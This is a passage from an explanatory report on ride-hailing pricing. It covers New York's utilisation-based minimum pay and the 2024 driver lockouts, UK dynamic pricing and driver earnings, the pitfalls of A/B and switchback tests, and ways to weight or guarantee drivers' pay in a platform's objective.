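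| | Reactive policy | Anticipatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted, rules hidden | 22% | 19% |
| Offers accepted, rules disclosed | 75% | 73% |
| Daily profit, rules hidden | $148,000 | $151,000 |
| Daily profit, rules disclosed | $142,600 | $151,300 |

Disclosing the pricing rules to drivers changed their behaviour in almost the same way under both policies, but it cost the platform 3.7 per cent of its profit under the reactive policy and nothing under the anticipatory one. While the rules were hidden, drivers declined most of the reactive policy's offers. Many then moved anyway, often to the places the platform had wanted to send them, so it got those moves for free. Once drivers had read the rules, they accepted the offers. The platform paid out about $3,400 a day more and earned about $2,000 less in commission.

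The reactive policy uses lost requests as a proxy for where cars will be needed next, and the proxy is least accurate as the evening peak ends. The policy sends drivers to zones that have just lost many requests, but few new requests are coming in by the time they arrive. Almost half of the extra payments came after 8 p.m. The policy had this weakness before disclosure too, but it cost less then because drivers turned down most of the offers.

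The 3.7 per cent figure may depend on the language model. Wang and Fielbaum ran the Manhattan experiment with only one model, Jev. In a smaller test with ten drivers, disclosure reduced the reactive policy's profit by 15 per cent with Jev and raised it by 48 per cent with Claude Haiku 5.5. The anticipatory policy's profit rose with both models. The finding that disclosure affects the two policies differently is therefore more reliable than the size of the loss.

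The simulation also suggests that unequal access to advice could create a gap in drivers' earnings. When 100 of the 500 drivers used the language model and the rest followed every platform instruction, the assisted drivers earned $7 to $21 a day more under the reactive policy than they would have by complying, while the others lost $3 to $5. Under the anticipatory policy, the assisted drivers gained $87 to $90 and the others also gained slightly, because most of the extra income came from riders who would otherwise have found no car.

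These simulations don't test log-offs, because the simulated drivers could not go offline, talk to each other or remember earlier decisions beyond a short history. They could hold back supply only by refusing requests. In the ten-driver test, the disclosed rules explained that a driver who refused a request would not count towards the zone's supply, which could raise the next fare, but the models still refused almost no requests.

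A forum post from 2015 that Yu and colleagues quote shows that real drivers had already worked out the log-off from experience, so a plain-language description of surge would tell them little new about it. They know much less about how the platform now sets their pay for each trip, so disclosure is more likely to affect which trips they accept than whether they log off. How much that costs a platform will depend on its pay rule. If the rule makes every trip worth accepting, drivers who read it have no reason to refuse any.

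## Pay formulas and reported averages

Platforms can also exploit a pay rule. New York City sets drivers' minimum pay partly by the utilisation rate, and in 2024 Uber and Lyft raised that rate by locking drivers out of their apps. In the United Kingdom, Uber's average share of the fare stayed the same after it changed its pricing, but most of the drivers whose pay researchers could track earned less per hour. In both cases, a summary figure was a poor measure of how drivers were doing.

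### New York's minimum-pay formula

Since February 2019, New York has required its large ride-hailing companies, now only Uber and Lyft, to pay drivers a minimum amount for each trip. One part of the payment is for the driver's time and another covers costs such as fuel and the car. But drivers also spend time waiting for requests and driving to pickups. The formula covers this time by dividing the basic pay for a trip by the utilisation rate of the whole industry:

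minimum pay = (rate per minute × minutes + rate per mile × miles) / utilisation rate

The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) gives an example. If drivers have a passenger for half of their logged-in time, a trip with basic pay of $20 must pay $40.

A company can raise the rate by reducing recorded waiting time, but not by sending cars to distant riders, because driving to a pickup counts as time without a passenger.

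Suppose drivers log 1,000 hours and carry passengers for 530 of them. Each trip lasts half an hour and has basic pay of $15. The companies then lock drivers out for 86 of the idle hours, and riders take the same trips as before.

| | Before lockouts | After lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded hours | 1,000 | 914 |
| Hours with a passenger | 530 | 530 |
| Utilisation rate | 53% | 58% |
| Minimum pay per trip | $28.30 | $25.86 |
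| Total pay for 1,060 trips | $30,000 | $27,414 |
| Pay per recorded hour | $30 | $30 |
| Pay per hour, including locked-out time | $30 | $27.41 |

Drivers lose 8.6 per cent of their pay, but pay per recorded hour stays at $30, so a regulator who checked only the hourly figure would miss the loss. A locked-out driver who goes home at least gains a free hour, but one who waits in the car to get back into the app works just as long for less pay.

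### The 53 per cent threshold

Under the more complicated rule in force in 2024, the commission calculated the previous calendar year's utilisation rate each January. If the rate was at least 53 per cent, the formula used 58 per cent for the following year. If it was lower, then from March the formula used the actual rate. In testimony transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes*, David Do, then head of the commission, said the commission wanted to avoid giving companies a reason to lock drivers out whenever utilisation dipped slightly.

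But the threshold meant that the companies could save a lot of money by raising the rate slightly to reach 53 per cent. Suppose drivers carry passengers for 520 of 1,000 hours, a rate of 52 per cent. The companies must then pay $28.85 for a trip with basic pay of $15. If they lock drivers out for 19 of the idle hours, the rate reaches 53 per cent and the formula switches to 58 per cent. Pay for the same trip falls to $25.86, a cut of 10 per cent from removing about 2 per cent of the recorded hours.

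The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, objected to the margin even without lockouts. In comments published in the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Proposed Rules* (2025), it calculated that drivers with an actual utilisation rate of 53 per cent were paid 8.6 per cent less than if the formula had used that rate. A driver who takes in $70,000 a year and spends $30,000 on the car would lose about 15 per cent of net income.

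### The 2024 lockouts

Uber and Lyft had locked drivers out in 2019 but stopped when the pandemic began. According to TTNews' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*, Uber started again in May 2024 and Lyft followed. The companies at first suggested that they locked drivers out when demand was low, but a Bloomberg investigation found lockouts at nearly all hours. Some drivers lost access in the middle of a shift. At the end of July, the mayor announced an agreement with the companies to reduce the lockouts drastically. Two months later, in *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates* (2024), the New York City Comptroller described the lockouts as ongoing and asked for the data behind the monthly rates.

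The Alliance reported that the lockouts had pushed Uber's utilisation rate above 60 per cent, the highest monthly figure on record. The commission's rules defined the rate in terms of drivers who had "made themselves available" for work. The Alliance argued that this included people who were trying to log in, but the data companies had to submit did not show those attempts. The commission could therefore tell that the recorded rate was too high but not by how much.

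Both sides agree that the companies used lockouts to keep utilisation up, but they disagree about who was to blame. Do accused the companies of gaming the system to get the rate back above 53 per cent and avoid paying drivers more. Uber called the accusation of manipulation false, but wrote that the utilisation rule had "necessitated" the restrictions. The purpose of the lockouts is therefore documented in Uber's own comments, unlike most of the aims of its pricing system.

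Uber argued that the commission had foreseen the lockouts. In October 2022, the commission's staff had noted that platforms would probably limit access to stay above 53 per cent. Uber also cited a 2018 study by the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich, on which the city based the formula. But the passage that the commission quotes from that study suggests limiting the entry of new drivers, lining up a driver's next trip before the current one ends, and promoting shared rides, not shutting out drivers who are already at work. The commission says that the companies instead kept adding drivers for years, and that shared rides have fallen by about 95 per cent since 2019.

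The companies were only partly responsible for the excess of drivers. Uber says it has kept a waiting list for new drivers since January 2024. The Alliance partly blames the commission, which licensed about 10,000 more vehicles under an exemption for electric cars.

The Independent Drivers Guild, another drivers' group, identified a problem with using one rate for the whole industry. When Lyft adds a driver, its riders get shorter waits, but any fall in the utilisation rate also raises Uber's costs, so Lyft bears only part of the cost of its own hiring. Separate rates would remove this incentive to overhire, but the Guild argues that they would leave Lyft, the smaller company, with too few cars to compete. The commission adds that lockouts can spread, because drivers shut out of one app move to the other, which then has too many drivers as well.

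This was a proxy failure for the regulator, which wanted companies to pay drivers for all their working time and used recorded utilisation to estimate how much of that time was unpaid. By locking drivers out, the companies reduced recorded working time without giving drivers more work. The failure is both adversarial and causal, like the drivers' log-offs at Reagan National Airport, except that here the platforms removed drivers from the count. For Uber and Lyft, the lockouts worked as intended, so their dispute with drivers is a conflict of interest.

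### The 2025 rules

The commission adopted new rules on 25 June 2025 that took effect on 1 August, as Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025) reports. The formula now uses fixed utilisation rates of 53.3 per cent for the time part of the payment and 68.5 per cent for the distance part. Both come from data for May 2023 to April 2024, the last 12 months before the new lockouts. The commission no longer updates the rates automatically and can change them only after public consultation.

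The companies must also give drivers 72 hours' notice before barring them on a particular day. Once a driver has logged on, the companies must allow access for at least 16 hours, with exceptions for misconduct and for refusing too many trips. They must report the reason whenever a driver is unavailable, including when they are limiting the number of drivers.

The separate rate for distance corrects another proxy. The old formula used the share of time spent with a passenger in place of the share of miles driven with one. Drivers who wait in a parked car use up time but cover no miles, so the share of miles is higher. Correcting this reduced the pay per mile, from $1.41 to $1.24 according to drivers who commented on the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025), a further change that September. The commission calculated that a 30-minute trip of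 7.5 miles would pay $29.07, about 5 per cent more than at 2024 rates. Long, fast trips benefit less and may pay less than before.

Fixed rates remove the automatic reward for lockouts, but they also remove the automatic penalty for having too many drivers. If actual utilisation fell to 48 per cent, drivers in the earlier example would earn about $27 per logged-in hour instead of $30, and the companies would not have to pay more per trip. The Alliance supported the new rules but shared this concern.

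Uber, by contrast, warned that drivers could stay logged in for 16 hours without intending to work, which would lower the recorded rate and raise pay at the next review. The exception for drivers who refuse too many trips should limit this. Still, both companies and drivers can gain by influencing the data before a review.

Uber told TTNews that it did not expect further lockouts and that the old rule had created "perverse incentives". Lyft said that the formula would still reduce drivers' opportunities and raise fares. The dispute has since shifted to permanent removal from the apps. Mint's *Could New York’s gig worker crackdown ripple into India?* explains that a 2026 city law lets companies remove drivers only for just cause or a genuine economic reason, but allows immediate removal in cases such as fraud or violence. Uber and Lyft sued, arguing that it would make unsafe drivers harder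 to remove. In July 2026 a federal judge blocked the city from enforcing the law, as Chiem (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Blocks NYC Uber, Lyft Driver Deactivation Law*.

New York's delivery workers have had a similar minimum-pay rule since 2023. It now requires apps to pay $22.13 an hour for time spent on deliveries and for some of the time workers spend signed in without a delivery. Streetsblog NYC's *Really Precarious* (2026) describes a city report that found the rule had raised wages. But the apps now schedule shifts, so workers can no longer log in whenever they like, and the apps can still temporarily lock them out of scheduling.

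### Simulating minimum pay with lockouts

Platforms may restrict drivers' access under a minimum wage even if the wage rule doesn't use a utilisation rate. Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets*, simulated two competing platforms in Amsterdam, with 2,000 potential riders and 200 potential drivers. Drivers can earn €12 an hour in another job and decide each day whether to drive. The platforms keep 20 per cent of fares and must top up the pay of any driver who earns less than the minimum. In the versions with lockouts, they admit one driver for every ten riders, choosing those who have worked most often.

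A minimum of €9.60 an hour made little difference to the number of drivers or their pay. The table shows the results for two higher minimums. Its last row shows driver surplus, which is the number of drivers multiplied by the amount they earn above €12.

| | No minimum | €12, no lockouts | €12, lockouts | €14.40, no lockouts | €14.40, lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 85 | 166 | 65 | 175 | 65 |
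| Average hourly income | €12.50 | €12.20 | €14.20 | €14.20 | €15.30 |
| Riders | 866 | 1,322 | 630 | 819 | 630 |
| Average wait (minutes) | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Platform's daily profit | €222 | −€620 | −€29 | −€2,400 | −€172 |
| Driver surplus per hour | €43 | €33 | €143 | €385 | €215 |

(The average income of €14.20 in the fourth column is slightly below the €14.40 minimum, a small inconsistency in the published figures.)

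Lockouts raise average income at both minimums, but the average leaves out drivers who have lost access. At €14.40, driver surplus drops from €385 to €215 an hour because 110 fewer people are driving. At €12, surplus rises, but only because the model assumes that every excluded driver can earn €12 elsewhere. If the same drivers could earn less than about €10.90 elsewhere, the lockouts would leave them worse off as a group.

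Riders are worse off in both cases. With a minimum of €12, lockouts cut the number of riders by more than half and lengthen the average wait by a minute and a half. The platforms lose almost nothing, because they have to top up the pay of fewer drivers.

The simulation helps explain why a minimum wage can lead platforms to restrict drivers' access, but it doesn't test New York's formula. A platform in the model saves money directly by excluding a driver who would need a top-up. In New York, companies pay by the trip, so locking out an idle driver reduces what they pay drivers only by raising the utilisation rate. The simulated lockouts also last all day, whereas New York drivers could lose access partway through a shift. Because the simulated platforms cannot change their commission, the model may overstate their losses.

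### Two definitions of working time

Waiting time costs Uber much less in the United Kingdom. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available for trips. Uber still pays them only for driving to a pickup and carrying a passenger, so it can add waiting drivers at little cost to itself.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, the full study behind the University of Oxford announcement mentioned earlier, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured British drivers' pay under both definitions. With help from Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, 258 drivers used their legal right to request their personal data from Uber and supplied records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

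The study compares drivers' pay before and after Uber introduced what it calls dynamic pricing, starting in London in February 2023. Uber had previously kept a fixed share of each fare, 20 per cent at first and later 25. It now sets fares and driver pay separately, as it does in the United States. The figures below are adjusted for inflation but do not subtract drivers' costs.

| Average hourly pay | Year before | Year after | Change |
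|---|---|---|---|
| All logged-in time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Uber's definition (pickups and trips only) | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of logged-in time that drivers spent on pickups and trips, which fell from about 60 per cent to 53 per cent. About four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from extra waiting, which Uber's definition leaves out. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for a request than carrying passengers.

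### How the average share stayed the same

Drivers received a mean of 75 per cent of the fare after the change, the same as before. But the median was 71 per cent, and only 46 per cent of drivers still averaged 75 per cent or more.

A few large shares can keep the mean up. Suppose five drivers used to receive 75 per cent each and now receive 68, 70, 71, 75 and 91 per cent. The mean is still 75, but the median is 71 and three of the five receive less than before.

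Drivers can also lose money when the mean share on their own trips stays the same. Suppose a driver completes one trip with a £10 fare and another with a £40 fare. Under the old system, the driver would get 75 per cent of each, or £37.50 in total. If Uber instead pays 90 per cent of the first fare and 60 per cent of the second, the mean share is still 75 per cent, but the driver gets £9 plus £24, or £33. Uber's part rises by 36 per cent, from £12.50 to £17.

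Binns and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. Uber kept a larger share of higher fares, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the rider had paid.

They also report that Uber's surplus, meaning fares minus driver pay, rose by 38 per cent per hour of trip time, from £8.47 to £11.70. This figure needs more caution than the pay comparison. It compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024, and they do not say that they adjusted the amounts for inflation. Uber's commission was also 20 per cent during the first year of the earlier period, and the later increase to 25 per cent would by itself increase the amount Uber kept from an unchanged fare by a quarter. The surplus is also not profit, since it leaves out Uber's other costs.

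After earlier press reports that Uber sometimes kept as much as 47 per cent, a spokesman had said that this was not the case when averaged over a week, and that Uber's share had been stable for many years. The study's mean supports the claim of stability, but that claim could be true even if most drivers' pay fell. Uber also calculates its weekly averages differently, by subtracting discounts to riders and outside charges from its share. Binns and colleagues left out discounts because Uber chooses to offer them, and charges such as London's congestion fee because they reimburse drivers for costs.

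### What happened to individual drivers

The researchers could follow 114 drivers from one year before dynamic pricing to one year after. Average pay per logged-in hour in this group fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Ninety-three drivers earned less per hour and 21 earned more. (The study calls this a larger drop than in the full sample, but the published figures show a smaller one. The smaller group's figures may not be adjusted for inflation.)

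Drivers who did better tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered, and more of their trips paid about 76 per cent of the fare. They did not differ clearly from the others in experience or hours worked. The differences are too small to explain much of the gap, and they don't show that accepting more trips would have helped the other 93.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether past trips could predict what a new trip would pay. A model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well, but one trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would. They conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' experience less useful. But a model trained on 2017 trips predicted 2023 pay fairly well, so the 2022 model's extreme result may partly reflect a problem with that model. Models trained after the change worked well again, which suggests that drivers could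 learn the new pattern.

The evidence has two larger weaknesses. The 258 drivers are a tiny fraction of about 100,000 in the country, and people who seek help with their data may be more likely to have had problems with Uber. The study also cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed at the same time. Drivers in the researchers' workshop blamed longer waits on a wave of new recruits, which could have happened under the old pricing too. The old fixed commission, however, would not have allowed Uber's share to vary from trip to trip.

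### Whose proxy was the average?

Uber has publicly cited its stable average share, but there is no evidence that its pricing system is designed to keep that average at any particular level. In February 2024 its chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on offering different trips to different drivers based on their preferences and behaviour. The statement shows that Uber intended to tailor offers, but it does not show what the system maximises.

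If Uber wanted more revenue after driver pay, the British results look like a conflict of interest between Uber and its drivers, because Uber's surplus rose while most of the drivers the study could follow earned less. The results would be a proxy failure for Uber if drivers it needed eventually left because of lower pay. Drivers' longer waits for trips suggest that Uber had plenty of drivers during the period studied.

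The average would become a proxy if a regulator or union used it to protect drivers' pay. New York's Independent Drivers Guild has asked the city to guarantee drivers at least 80 per cent of the fare, after government fees. If such a guarantee applied to the mean of the percentages paid on each trip, a platform could satisfy it by paying drivers a larger share of cheap fares and a smaller share of expensive ones, as in the example with the £10 and £40 fares. A guarantee that applied to each trip, or to a driver's total fares for the week, would prevent this.

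## Testing and limiting a pricing objective

A platform can test a price by trying it and measuring whether it improves the intended outcome as well as the proxy. The usual method is an A/B test, which gives a random half of users the new price and compares them with the other half. In ride-hailing, the result can be badly wrong because both halves share the same cars.

### Two groups, one set of cars

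Suppose 200 people open the app in an hour and the available cars can make 100 trips. Half of the people would request a ride at the standard fare, and 60 per cent would request one at a discount. The platform offers the discount to a random half of the 200 and assigns cars to requests at random.

| | No discount | Test: discounted half | Test: other half | Discount for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
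| People who open the app | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Requests | 100 | 60 | 50 | 120 |
| Trips | 100 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 100 |
| Completion rate | 100% | 91% | 91% | 83% |

The discount adds no trips, because every car was already busy, but the test suggests a 20 per cent increase because the discounted riders took trips from the others. If everyone got the discount, one request in six would fail. The test doesn't show this harm to reliability, because both halves have the same completion rate. With some spare cars, the extra requests would mainly lengthen pickups, again for both halves.

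Lecture slides for the university course ORIE 5355 give a similar example from Airbnb. Lowering fees on half of the listings raises their bookings by 3 per cent, but lowering fees on all listings leaves total bookings flat.

Dividing drivers into two groups doesn't solve the problem, because giving some drivers a new version changes their behaviour, which can change the behaviour of the rest (*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, 2020). *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (Weintraub, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) discusses the bias in both kinds of test.

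Lyft has tried to correct for this bias. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021) describes a test that divided drivers equally between an old and a new system. If a rider had five drivers from the new system and three from the old nearby, the researchers doubled each number to estimate that the rider would have had ten drivers nearby if all drivers used the new system and six if all used the old. A machine-learning model then predicted how likely the rider was to request a trip in each case. Some bias remained because all the drivers saw the same prices, which depended partly on where the new system had sent drivers. In validation experiments, Lyft found that this remaining bias was small. But the correction uses predicted trips instead of observed ones, so a flaw in the model could make the wrong system look better.

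### Switching the whole market

A switchback test avoids the problem by giving everyone in a market the same version at any one time and alternating between versions. Kastelman and Ramesh (2018) describe how DoorDash, a food-delivery company, uses such tests by region. These tests aim to estimate what *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) calls the global average treatment effect, the difference between using the new version for everyone indefinitely and not using it at all. In the discount example, a switchback would compare 100 trips with 100 trips and correctly find no gain.

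Switchbacks have a different weakness, called carryover, in which one period affects the next. Suppose a new fare would bring ten extra cars to an area if it lasted. The cars take 20 minutes to arrive, and they stay for 20 minutes after the old fare returns. If the platform alternates the fares every hour, the extra cars are there for 40 minutes of each new-fare hour and 20 minutes of each old-fare hour. The measured difference then averages 3.3 cars instead of ten. With three-hour blocks, it averages 7.8. The platform could get the right answer by ignoring the first 20 minutes of every block, but with hourly blocks it would discard a third of its data.

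Anyone running a switchback experiment also has to know how long the effect of a switch carries over. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), which uses a ride-sharing simulator based on New York taxi records, notes that this effect may persist indefinitely and spread to nearby drivers.

Longer blocks reduce carryover but leave fewer blocks to compare. According to *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024), ride-hailing tests rarely last more than two weeks, and the effects they are meant to detect are typically between 0.5 and 2 per cent. Two weeks contain 336 one-hour blocks or 112 three-hour blocks. If revenue in each block varied by about 10 per cent for unrelated reasons, the margin of error would be about 2.1 percentage points with one-hour blocks and 3.7 with three-hour blocks. With either block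 length, the test could miss an effect of the usual size. Platforms can reduce the margin of error by adjusting for the time of day and testing in several cities.

The switching schedule can also cause errors. If a platform alternates between two versions every hour, the period from 8 to 9 a.m. always gets the same version, because a day has an even number of hours. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) warns that the platform could then mistake the morning peak for an effect of the price, and studies time blocks of random length instead.

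Even a well-designed switchback can't show what people learn over time. If the fare changes every three hours, riders can't get used to a new price level, and people don't become drivers because of a few hours of higher pay. Feng and Bauman (2022), in *Balancing Network Effects, Learning Effects, and Power in Experiments*, describe how DoorDash had to trade off avoiding interference, capturing what people learn and having enough data. In a simulator, researchers can run the same market under each price for as long as they like. A single field experiment can't show how the same market would have behaved under each price over the same period, as *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out in its own simulation of ride-hailing prices. A platform that adopts whichever price wins a two-week test is therefore using the two-week result as a proxy for the long run.

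### Eight weeks in 36 cities

The eight-week adjustment in drivers' hourly earnings mentioned earlier is the best evidence on how far the two can differ. It followed changes to Uber's base fares, which are the rates per mile and per minute before any surge. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) studied 36 US cities for 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed base fares several times in every city and made large cuts in many of them in January 2015 and January 2016. For each city and week, the researchers calculated the price without surge of a typical trip of 6 miles and 16 minutes. They then compared cities whose fares had changed with cities whose fares had not at that time, controlling for lasting differences between cities, steady trends within each city and events that affected all of them.

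In the first week after a 10 per cent fare increase, drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6 per cent. By the eighth week, the gain had shrunk to about 1 per cent and was no longer clearly different from zero. The next table gives the average long-run effects of the same increase.

| Outcome | Effect of a 10% higher base fare |
|---|---|
| Average surge multiplier | −2% |
| Utilisation rate | −7% |
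| Median wait for a car | −6% |
| Total hours with a passenger | −2.5% |
| Drivers' hourly earnings | +0.7% (may be zero) |

These figures are consistent with each other. A fare 10 per cent higher, a surge multiplier 2 per cent lower and a utilisation rate 7 per cent lower leave hourly earnings almost unchanged, since 1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93 is almost exactly 1. Better pay led drivers to work more hours while riders took fewer trips, so each driver spent more time waiting. A two-week test would have ended before most of the fall in hourly earnings that followed the initial rise.

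Uber may have made a similar mistake when it set these fares. Hall and colleagues cite press reports about leaked company spreadsheets, which calculated how many more trips a driver would need to make after a fare cut to earn the same as before. If the reports are right, the calculations left out how riders and drivers would respond. The researchers also understood that the pricing team looked mainly at utilisation, along with surge and hourly earnings. Their account of Uber's aims is useful but second-hand, since none of the three took part in the decisions. Two of them were Uber employees and shareholders, but Uber had no right to review the paper before publication.

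The model also gives a way to tell whether riders and drivers want the same price change. It assumes that riders travel more when the service becomes a better deal for them, and that drivers work more when driving does. Changes in total travel and total work after a fare increase can therefore show whether each group was better off at the old fare.

| Hours with a passenger | Hours drivers work | What this implies about the old fare |
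|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Too high for both sides |
| Fall | Rise | Riders want it lower and drivers want it higher |
| Rise | Rise | Too low for both sides |

If both totals move in the same direction, a platform that cares about either riders or drivers has set the wrong fare. If they move in opposite directions, riders' and drivers' interests conflict. Uber's changes fell in the middle row throughout the period. Fare increases probably helped drivers a little and hurt riders, even though hourly earnings barely changed.

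A regulator could use this test without knowing the platform's objective if it had both totals for a few months after a fare change that was not a response to demand. The test doesn't cover the platform's profit. It would also be harder to apply now because Uber no longer pays drivers a fixed share of the fare, so a fare increase might not raise drivers' pay.

### Predicting the long run from short-term measures

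Platforms rarely want to wait months before adopting a price. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that companies often rely on short tests to decide on changes they mean to keep. Instead of waiting, they can measure a surrogate, a short-term outcome that predicts the long-term one. Doctors, for example, may use tumour size to predict how long a patient will live. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several short-term outcomes into a single prediction, which they call a surrogate index.

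This works only if the surrogates capture every way the change affects the long-term outcome. Suppose past data show that cutting the average wait by a minute brings back two more riders in every hundred the next quarter. A fare increase cuts waits by a minute, so the platform predicts a gain of two riders. But the higher fare also drives away five riders in every hundred, whatever their wait, so the platform loses three overall. Adding the fare to the index would help if the platform has reliable evidence of how fares affect whether riders return.

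Lyft uses a broader set of surrogates, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Lyft — Beyond A/B Testing* (2026), a summary of a post by the company's engineers. They include bad experiences for riders and drivers, such as long waits, surge, cancellations, low driver earnings and idle time. Lyft first estimates how a change in prices or incentives affects these experiences, and checks this estimate with switchbacks. It then estimates how the experiences affect later behaviour, and checks that by dividing users into groups. Finally, it compares the full prediction with tests in which some whole regions get the new policy and others don't. This last check matters most because it can reveal effects the surrogates miss.

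*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that Uber built for food delivery, which estimates how late deliveries affect customers' later spending. Uber's real results are confidential, so the team evaluated the system in a simulated market with 100,000 customers. In one experiment, they increased the supply of couriers by 25 per cent and compared the results of a 28-day switchback test with those of a 120-day increase.

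| Effect of 25% more couriers | Switchback alone | Switchback plus Uber's system | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries (percentage points) | −8.4 | – | −8.4 |
| Customer spending | +1.6% | +11.0% | +10.5% |

The switchback measured lateness correctly but missed most of the gain in spending, because customers order more as they gradually come to trust the service, and they carry that trust into the periods with fewer couriers. In another simulated experiment, with a faster way of assigning couriers, the gain in spending was 0.9 per cent in the first week and levelled off at nearly 6 per cent after about three months.

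The predicted gain depends heavily on the method used to link the surrogate to the outcome. For the faster assignment, simply comparing customers after late and punctual orders predicted a gain of 61 per cent, about ten times the true figure. Late orders differ from punctual ones in other ways, such as the day of the week and the distance. A neural network that adjusted for these differences still predicted 17 per cent. Uber's preferred method, which weights the orders so that the late and punctual groups match on average, predicted 5.3 per cent.

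This method assumes that lateness is random among orders with the same details, which is true in the simulator because Qiu and colleagues built it that way. In a real market, an unrecorded problem such as a badly run restaurant could cause both late deliveries and lost customers. The result also concerns lateness, so it doesn't show that the method would work for prices.

Optimising a surrogate may also change what it means. In the simulator, a delivery is late if it arrives at least 20 minutes after the quoted time. A company could reduce the number of late deliveries by quoting longer times, which would raise its forecast of customer spending even though no meal arrived sooner.

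### Giving drivers a weight

If tests show that a single proxy leaves out something important, the platform can add the missing factor to the objective. In the worked example near the start of this report, with fares of $20, $40 and $60, a platform that maximises rider surplus alone charges $20. If it adds driver surplus with a weight of 0.2, so that a dollar to drivers counts as much as 20 cents to riders, it charges $40. Riders lose $50 and drivers gain $275. Any weight between about 0.18 and 1.71 gives the same fare, so the platform doesn't need to know the right weight precisely.

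Jalota and Tsao (2026), in *Informal and Privatized Transit*, found a similar pattern in a model of shared auto-rickshaws in Nalasopara, India. (Tsao works at Lyft.) About 90,000 riders a day use 18 fixed routes to and from a railway station. In the model, a planner sets the fare on each route, up to 25 per cent above its current level, and drivers choose which to serve. When the planner maximises only the number of riders, fares are as low as drivers will accept. Adding a small weight on drivers' profit raises that profit substantially and loses few riders.

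The harm to riders looks small partly because the model measures it by how many people travel. A fare increase that deters nobody therefore appears harmless, although every rider pays more. The small loss of riders is also clearest when the planner can assign drivers to routes. When drivers choose their own routes, both ridership and profit are roughly 20 to 30 per cent below their best possible levels for most weights, because too many drivers choose the profitable routes.

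The driver side of the objective also depends on an estimate. Jalota and Tsao assume that a driver's costs are 80 per cent of the fares from a full vehicle, based on figures for drivers' spending. A ride-hailing platform that adds driver welfare to its objective would need a similar estimate, because its records don't include drivers' costs. If the platform used gross pay per trip instead, it could improve its score by favouring long trips, even if drivers waited longer between them.

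### Guaranteeing a minimum

A hard minimum income protects drivers regardless of the weights in the objective. In the Nalasopara model, drivers typically make about 250 rupees ($3) a day in profit. When the planner maximised the number of riders, guaranteeing drivers up to 450 rupees had little effect on ridership, and total driver profit rose in step with the guarantee. Above 450 rupees, ridership and total driver profit both fell, because the routes could no longer support every driver at that income and the higher fares needed put riders off.

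The level at which a minimum becomes harmful will be different in ride-hailing. Auto-rickshaws in the model follow fixed routes and leave full, so they have no long drives to individual pickups and no wild goose chases. The number of potential drivers is also fixed in the model, whereas higher pay from Uber brings in more drivers and reduces each one's share of the trips. Jalota and Tsao say only that their model may apply to ride-sharing. The general pattern is more likely to carry over, since a low minimum also made little difference and a high one was harmful in the Amsterdam simulation described earlier.

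In February 2024, Lyft began guaranteeing drivers in some large markets at least 70 per cent of what their riders paid each week, after taxes and other outside charges. In *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) compared drivers who had come under the guarantee with similar drivers who had not. Their data covered 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighbouring markets that did not yet have the guarantee. Drivers under the guarantee worked more hours per week, with estimates of the increase ranging from 8.6 to 33.3 per cent depending on the method. They also earned more per hour and per trip, and more riders opened the app.

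Li and colleagues conclude that drivers, riders and Lyft all benefited. But Lyft also began to show drivers what each rider had paid, so the guarantee may not explain the whole effect. A more serious problem is that the data count working time only from when a driver accepts a trip until the passenger gets out, which leaves out the wait for a request. In Uber's 36 cities, longer waits erased most of the gain from higher fares. The study follows drivers for 12 weeks, long enough for the market to adjust, but its measure of hourly pay can't show whether they waited longer.

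The guarantee also makes the driver's share of the fare a proxy for adequate pay. Suppose a driver works 40 hours in a week and riders pay $1,000 for the trips. The driver is guaranteed at least $700, or $17.50 an hour. If more drivers then join and the same 40 hours bring in only $800, Lyft can meet the guarantee by paying $560, or $14 an hour. *Maharashtra Rolls Out New Aggregator Policy* (Pathak, 2026) reports that the Indian state goes further and requires platforms to give drivers at least 80 per cent of the fare, but this rule has the same weakness. New York's 2025 rules avoid this weakness but depend on an estimate of unpaid time that can go out of date.

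### Slowing prices down

A platform can also limit how far or how fast prices move. Like early stopping and staying near a known policy, this reduces the harm a bad forecast can do. Such limits would be a large change from current practice. Patil (2026), in *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing*, says that prices can change meaningfully within two minutes.

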